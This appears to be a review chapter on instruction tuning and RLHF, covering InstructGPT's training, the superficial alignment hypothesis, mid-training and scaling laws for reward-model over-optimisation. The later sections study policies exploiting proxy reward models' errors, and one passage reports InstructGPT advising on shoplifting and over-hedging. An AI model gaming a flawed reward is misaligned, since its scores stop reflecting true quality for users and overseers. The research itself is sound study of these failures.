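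Increasing the KL penalty did not preserve all of the original model's abilities, though it looks simpler than adding a pretraining term. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-3 as the reference model and no pretraining term. They raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to as much as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the policy's reward fell sharply.

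The InstructGPT paper concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to preserving the model's other abilities. This may be because the KL penalty is averaged over responses to customers' prompts, so it measures only how far the policy has moved on those prompts. A policy can stay close to the reference model when it writes advertisements and still get worse at French. Raising β, the weight on the penalty, then mostly limits changes to the behaviour that the reward is meant to change. The pretraining term applies to other text, so it competes less directly with the reward.

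The two terms also penalize different mistakes. The KL penalty is large when the policy often writes text that the reference model rarely would, whereas the next-token loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to text that occurs in the data, such as a correct translation. The next-token loss therefore guards more directly against forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues do not report results for a KL penalty computed on pretraining text, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the text and how much from using a next-token loss instead of a KL penalty.

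The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term in place. Human ratings were best when the penalty's coefficient, β, was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

Bringing back the pretraining objective also has a drawback, since GPT-3 learned from that objective to answer a request for a story with more writing assignments. Ouyang and colleagues warn that it may make some unwanted behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains that behaviour. On TruthfulQA, human raters found the models trained with PPO more truthful and informative than GPT-3, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretraining term, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The term may have restored some of the popular falsehoods that the reward had discouraged.

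### Hedging, false premises and harmful requests

InstructGPT often failed differently from GPT-3. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's distance. It mentioned only near the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

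Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the models hedged partly because labellers had been told to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. Labellers may then have tended to prefer cautious answers. The reward model would have learned to score caution highly, and PPO would have trained the model to hedge more, even where the answer was obvious. This would resemble the copied summaries of 2019, where labellers' habits also shaped the reward, though here the habit was a reasonable one applied too widely. The researchers did not test this explanation by counting how often the models hedged or by training a model without that instruction.

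Ouyang and colleagues explain InstructGPT's reply about the socks by a lack of examples, since few training prompts contained a false premise. The instructions for the final evaluation did cover false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer says that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" is a bad one. InstructGPT's reply about the socks began much like the bad answer. Ouyang and colleagues thought that deliberately collecting prompts that made the model fail would greatly reduce both faults.

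The models also had trouble following requests with several constraints, such as a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Because InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, it was also more likely to comply with harmful ones. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice, such as switching bar codes. Labellers had put helpfulness first, so the training did little to encourage refusals. InstructGPT's toxicity also depended on its instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request it had no advantage. When the prompt asked for offensive text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

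### Whose choices and whose prompts

All the win rates depend on the judgment of a small group. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from South-East Asia or the United States. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Labellers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, but the researchers paid for only one opinion on most comparisons, so they could seldom tell where labellers disagreed.

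Ziegler and colleagues had warned against testing a model with the people who trained it, so Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers who had produced no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the training labellers and tested them on the rest. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of choices by the labellers left out of training, compared with 72.4 per cent for those included. Both results are good evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of individual labellers. They are weaker evidence about the wider public, because the newly hired labellers came through the same two companies.

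Labellers also judged answers to customers' requests, and had to guess what each customer meant from the prompt alone, without knowing what the answer was for.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, so they tended to be plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which more often set up a document for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these prompts. The style of the prompts therefore does not explain the whole advantage, but the exact margins, such as 85 per cent, still reflect what one company's customers were asking for in 2021.

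### Unlocking abilities

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for customers who used its language models through their own software. In its announcement, OpenAI said that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the training could teach only a limited amount because it used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT of the largest model took about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and reinforcement learning about 1.6 per cent.

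InstructGPT's fine-tuning used little computation, so it probably didn't teach the model many new facts, but this doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour was new. Its responses to requests unlike those in its training are better evidence. Code and languages other than English were a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, yet InstructGPT wrote a story about a frog in French and explained the purpose of a list in some code, though not quite correctly. The ability to write French must have come from pretraining, and the habit of doing what was asked carried over to it, but not completely to every language. When asked for the frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it almost entirely in English.

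The models that customers received are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than the paper is. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that they came from "a similar but slightly different training method". It later said that it had trained several of its early instruction-following models, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, by SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. That method uses human judgments to choose what the model imitates and needs no reward model or PPO.

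## 2023–2026: how much instruction following pretraining can supply

If fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that a base model already has, as OpenAI suggested about InstructGPT, it should need very little instruction data. Starting in 2023, researchers tested this with less and less instruction data, and in some experiments with no instructions at all.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

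In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on only 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers used only SFT, with no reward model.

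Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better on 43 per cent of prompts against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard, and 65 per cent against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model after SFT on 52,000 examples.

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. This is close to the document account of GPT-3, with fine-tuning selecting the kind of document and pretraining supplying its content.

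The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 that were excellent. Most of those prompts had a training example in a similar format, so the researchers also tested 20 that did not, and LIMA failed on 4. That failure rate is slightly higher, but the sample is too small to show much more than that LIMA could handle unfamiliar kinds of request. LIMA could also hold a conversation without having seen any in fine-tuning, though it improved a lot when the researchers added 30 example dialogues.

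### Prompting without fine-tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token by token what fine-tuning changes. They had the fine-tuned chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the request and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The largest differences were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" or the start of a refusal.

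The differences also shrank as the answer went on. Part of this is due to the test's design, because the base model was always continuing the chat model's words. Once an answer has begun, predicting the text means continuing that answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence that base models can finish a good answer than that they would start one.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens before the user's request. These describe a helpful and honest assistant and give three example questions with answers in a chatbot's style. The example answers address the question in a friendly way, usually list some points, and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the base models' answers from 1 to 5.

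| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, so the chatbot style mattered a good deal, at least to these judges. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need fine-tuning.

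In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that it did less well on MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Model | First request: URIAL | First request: fine-tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: fine-tuned |
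|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, which explains part of the gap. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its official fine-tuned version. On first requests, prompting and SFT did about equally well when both used the same small set of good examples. So the official versions probably do better because they received much more training, not because prompting is generally weaker.

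Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from how tokens were chosen. The URIAL researchers had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Under those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling more randomly made the base model much worse but hardly affected the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had made good answers less dependent on the settings.

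### Training on answers without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on LIMA's answers with the instructions removed, so nothing in the training connected an answer to a request. They compared these models with the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, using a language model as the judge. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

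| Model | Base model wins | Answers-only model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already gives the answer to an instruction a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction, but gives some other continuation a higher probability than any answer. To check this, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers. Base Llama-2-7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4 per cent of the time.

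A made-up example shows why training on answers alone could work. Suppose a base model is given an instruction and continues with another instruction with probability 0.90, the right answer with probability 0.08, and an answer to something else with probability 0.02. Training that makes every answer 50 times as likely relative to other text changes the proportions to 0.90, 4 and 1. Once these are rescaled to sum to 1, the right answer has a probability of 0.68, although the training never showed which answer was right.

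Even the style of the training answers did not matter much. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time and tested it on general requests. The model won 23.7 per cent of comparisons after training on school mathematics problems, 22.9 per cent after poems, 16.9 per cent after short Python programs and 14.6 per cent after recipes. The model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how US states got their names. Only training on chess games did not help, and that model answered almost everything with a list of moves.

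The researchers suspected that the change needed to produce instruction following was very simple. Lin and colleagues' token counts could not show this, because knowing that two models usually agree doesn't tell you how hard the rest is. A weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, and working out the other 5 per cent could be very difficult. So Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the base model's probabilities:

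1. Make it steadily more likely that the answer ends.
2. Raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts.
3. Penalise any token that the answer already contains.

With these rules and no further training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons against a small model instruction-tuned on 1,000 examples, about as many as it won after training on the best of the narrow tasks. The rules made it more likely to attempt an answer, but its printed answers, while coherent, often missed the point.

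### What fine-tuning may add

A judge can prefer the answers of a less capable model, and much of the evidence so far rests on such preferences. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24 per cent of the time.

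Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type as they added training examples. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples and showed no sign of levelling off early. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

This is strong evidence that a few examples are not enough for every task, but weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, because more examples could also make a model better at using what it learned in pretraining. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, add that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt to answer correctly. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake, and a model that has learned from such books may likewise follow a question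 with a wrong answer. A base model's low score is therefore a poor measure of what it could do.

Kung and Peng (2023) found in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* that instruction tuning could teach less than it appeared to. They removed everything from the training instructions except the permitted outputs, and in another test gave the models examples with wrong answers. The models did about as well as with the original instructions. When training data was scarce, instruction tuning scored 43 per cent on new classification tasks, compared with 42.6 per cent for random guessing and 30 per cent for the untuned model. A model can therefore gain 13 points just by learning to give an answer of the permitted kind, without getting any better at the task.

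The argument was hard to settle partly because nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "format" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both with a quantity of information:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score.

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or changes to the weights it contains, but not the model itself. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found. They compressed prompts and examples using the model's predictions, so that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. Examples close to what the model would have written therefore add very little to the length.

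The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. Following instructions took longer programs. On IFEval, which checks requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword, the models reached their best scores only with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

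Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after their developers fine-tuned them. The fine-tuned models scored somewhat higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised their scores further. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and fine-tuning shortens the program needed to reach it. But the developers had fine-tuned the models on training data for both tests, which could explain part of the effect.

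The researchers count these results in favour of the hypothesis, but they decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the change to count as superficial. Someone could therefore accept all their figures and still reject the hypothesis. OLMo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs did not score substantially higher.

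*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) may offer a more useful distinction, between making behaviour the model can already produce more likely and extending the range of behaviour it can produce. Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning does only one of these. SFT on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning under a strong KL penalty may only make existing behaviour more likely.

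Experiments from November 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model the form of an answer, but can also harm its internal processing. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a little supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models, including Gemma 3, fine-tuning reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer. The change involved weights in the early layers, so it went beyond output format.

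There is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to respond to a single ordinary request. The evidence is much weaker for long conversations and difficult reasoning, where further training keeps helping.

### Instruction data before fine-tuning

These experiments are easiest to interpret if the base model learned only from ordinary text, but this is now often not the case. Many developers have added a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. It still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a mixture with more mathematics, code and other selected material, often including instructions with answers.

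*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the mid-training data that developers have disclosed. MiniCPM's included UltraChat, a set of chatbot-style dialogues, and OLMo 2's included a version of FLAN, the collection that Wei and colleagues used for instruction tuning. Nemotron-4 and Yi-Lightning also used question-and-answer or instruction data at this stage. Chan and colleagues count mid-training as part of pretraining, so under their definition a model trained on thousands of instructions can still count as a base model.

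Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an OLMo model from February 2024 because its developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. The results were similar to those for Llama 2, for which they had no such assurance. Their finding is therefore more convincing than tests on newer base models would be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise ran most of their experiments on models taken from the end of the first training stage. For recent models, even that stage may include some instruction data, because people post chatbot conversations online and a web crawl could collect them unintentionally.

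It is less clear how much the added data matters. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that making instructions about 1 per cent of training samples greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) reports a different result from controlled tests on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The tests added code, mathematics or FLAN in mid-training, then fine-tuned the models on several datasets. For the largest model, code in mid-training lowered the later loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, but FLAN left the loss on LIMA's examples at 3.316.

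The two findings need not conflict. Liu and colleagues used small models, FLAN consists of academic tasks unlike LIMA's, and next-token loss is a poor measure of answer quality, as Zhou and colleagues also found with LIMA. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether their models followed instructions before fine-tuning, which is what matters for deciding whether a base model is a clean test.

### Changing pretraining itself

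Korbak, Shi and colleagues had already altered pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each piece of training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and users could request the good kind by starting with its marker. This cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The study dealt with toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code rather than instructions, but it shows that a model can learn from bad text without producing it by default.

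Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and turned all the pretraining text into instructions and answers. They started with about 18 million questions and requests from search engines, forums and chatbot logs, and replaced specific details with blanks to make templates. Software matched these templates to web documents, filled in the blanks, and took an answer from each document. At least 80 per cent of each answer had to be excerpted from the document. A separate model scored the pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or more.

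They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on these pairs and others on the original documents, using the same number of tokens for both. The table shows the results for two collections of documents.

| Test | 23 billion tokens: documents | 23 billion tokens: pairs | 300 billion tokens: documents | 300 billion tokens: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (mostly knowledge) | 17.8% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 33.0% |
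| MixEval, hard questions | 14.0% | 19.2% | 17.1% | 21.8% |
| MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

In direct comparisons, a judge preferred the model trained on pairs 73.6 per cent of the time with the smaller collection and 63.6 per cent with the larger. It also beat models trained on other kinds of rewritten text, including question-and-answer pairs from an earlier method. Patel and colleagues think the variety of real users' requests explains its advantage.

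The result supports the view of Kenton and colleagues that much of the fault lay in the choice of text, since the model still learned by predicting tokens. But it doesn't show that pretraining on pairs is better than the usual sequence, because the models trained on documents had no instruction tuning afterwards. Models that had already been fine-tuned also designed, filled in and judged the pairs, so the pairs contain some information from those models. The researchers concede that their model is probably worse at predicting ordinary documents.

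### Instructions that fine-tuned models still fail to follow

Fine-tuned models can still answer in the usual way when told to answer differently. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told five Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. They counted how often each model gave the usual answer anyway. They included only questions the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, which separates disobeying the instruction from not knowing the answer.

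| Multiple-choice test | Usual answer given, 0.8 billion parameters | Usual answer given, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

Picking one of the four options at random would give the usual answer 25 per cent of the time. The smallest model gave it far more often, and the largest hardly ever did. In 2022, Jang and colleagues had found the opposite, with larger models doing worse on negated instructions. Larger models did not always follow instructions better, though. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy but failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

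Models can also have trouble following simple instructions about format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) asked 20 instruction-tuned open models to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of the right option. They kept the questions the same and changed the labels. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63.1 per cent with the labels 1 to 4, 42.2 per cent with A to D and 32.6 per cent with I to IV. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 65.4 per cent with numbers to 2.9 per cent with Roman numerals.

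Any reply other than the bare label counted as wrong, so the lower scores reflect failures to follow the format as well as wrong choices. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which may have made them less reliable. But under the same conditions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored between 78.7 and 79.9 per cent with all three kinds of label, while two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had gaps of more than 60 points between their best and worst scores.

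In another test the researchers left the options blank, so a model could only guess, and any valid label would be right about a quarter of the time. The models scored 23.3 per cent when the labels were numbers but 13.9 per cent when they were letters, which suggests that only slightly more than half of their replies to the lettered questions were a single permitted letter. Adding three worked examples to the original questions brought no significant improvement. Lim and Lim found the same preference for some labels over others in the base models, and conclude that it came from pretraining and survived instruction tuning.

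## 2022–2024: measuring how far a reward model can be optimised

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues showed that optimising a policy too far against a reward model makes its summaries worse. They measured this at only a few levels of optimisation, because people had to compare summaries at each one. Predicting where the decline starts would take far more measurements, and human labels were too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost by using one reward model in place of human labellers.

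### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. A model trained with SFT on InstructGPT's example answers wrote pairs of responses. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimisation.

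They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means an average improvement of half a standard deviation, as measured by the gold model.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

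gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. Roughly, α describes how much the early optimisation gains, and β describes how quickly the gains run out. Researchers also use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.

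Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α ÷ (2β), where the gold score is α² ÷ (4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α ÷ β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

In an invented example, α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, while α is 0.5 and β is 0.18 for reinforcement learning. The gold score then peaks at 1 for best-of-n, when d = 2 (4 nats), and at 1.065 for reinforcement learning, when d = 5.9 (35 nats).

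| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.86 |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain by twice the distance at which the gain peaks, while reinforcement learning loses it at 2.7 times the distance of its own peak, or 259 nats in this example.

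Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this problem, but the new formula was substantially worse at predicting the rest of a curve from its early part. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which rose roughly in line with d but not closely enough to be predicted from it.

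They interpreted α as reflecting random errors in the proxy, which slow the gains, and β as reflecting mainly responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. When Leo Gao summarised the paper on LessWrong, a reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that one simple kind of noise can be cleanly separated, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

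### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Researchers can calculate the divergence of best-of-n without measuring it. Take any response and let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n × u^(n−1), so

KL = average of log(n × u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u.

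The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

This comes to 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses, so best-of-n soon becomes impractical. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach 10 nats.

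The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper limit. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when n draws are unlikely to contain any response twice. For n = 1,000, even the most likely response should have a probability well below one in a million. Long answers easily meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

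This correction does not affect the best test of the best-of-n law. Gao and colleagues proposed the law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the law predicted the new part of the curve well. Because they calculated d from n alone, the law in effect predicts the gold score from the number of draws, whatever the true divergence was. They tested the reinforcement-learning law less strictly. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the later part, but they had already seen complete curves when they chose the formula.

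### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were safer to optimise because the gold score peaked higher and later. The coefficients changed smoothly, by a roughly constant amount each time the proxy's parameter count grew by a given factor. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Because β appears inside an exponential, small changes in it have large effects. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.18 to 0.15 moves the peak from 35 to 106 nats and raises the gold score at the peak from 1.065 to 1.55.

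More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients did not follow as regular a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly did better than guessing. To check whether they needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over. The loss on unseen pairs went from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), and the gold score after optimisation did not change. Training once on 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and much better gold scores, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more passes over the same ones. Larger proxies did not get past the threshold with noticeably less data, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers warned that it might be specific to their setup.

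They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on unseen pairs are equally robust, whether the low loss comes from a larger model or from more data. If this held generally, developers could use the loss to judge a reward model's robustness before optimising against it. It does not seem to hold for small differences in loss. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports results for five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

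The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation, although a more capable model might have been expected to find the proxy's errors faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two policy sizes, and cites work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

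### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting policy than best-of-n before reaching the same gold score, and also before that score began to fall. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts the difference at about ten times. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy already gives, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step. Divergence is therefore a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between the scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

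Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold score at any given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which means it produced a different policy, but this brought no gain in gold score.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. On LessWrong, leogao added that the result had not always appeared with other settings, though it had recurred in other environments. He said the team was less confident in it than in the rest of the paper. He guessed that the wasted proxy score arose because penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and something odd happens during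 those steps.

Even if the result is right, a penalty can still be useful. Ouyang and colleagues had found that people rated InstructGPT poorly when it was trained without one. That would happen if a training run of fixed length, with no penalty to slow it, went past the point where the model's quality peaked.

The law for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one as the policy changes. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

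k × (d ÷ k) × (α − β × log(d ÷ k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

Using k stages instead of one adds β × d × log k to the gold score. With the invented coefficients and d = 6, two stages add 0.75 and four add 1.5. Each further gain of 0.75 requires doubling the number of reward models. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k, because each stage then covers a short distance, where the law breaks down. Wang and colleagues describe later work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time, which broadly fits the prediction.

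### Ensembles of reward models

If a policy scores well by exploiting one reward model's mistakes, scoring each response with several models, called an ensemble, might help, as long as the models make different mistakes. When asked on LessWrong whether an ensemble of ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would beat a single model with 100 million, leogao guessed that a simple ensemble would do a lot worse.

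Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in nearly the same setup, using open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Human labellers often disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons, so in most experiments the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the gold model's labels. Each ensemble had five proxies, all trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

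They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they called worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the score of a response that the models disagree about.

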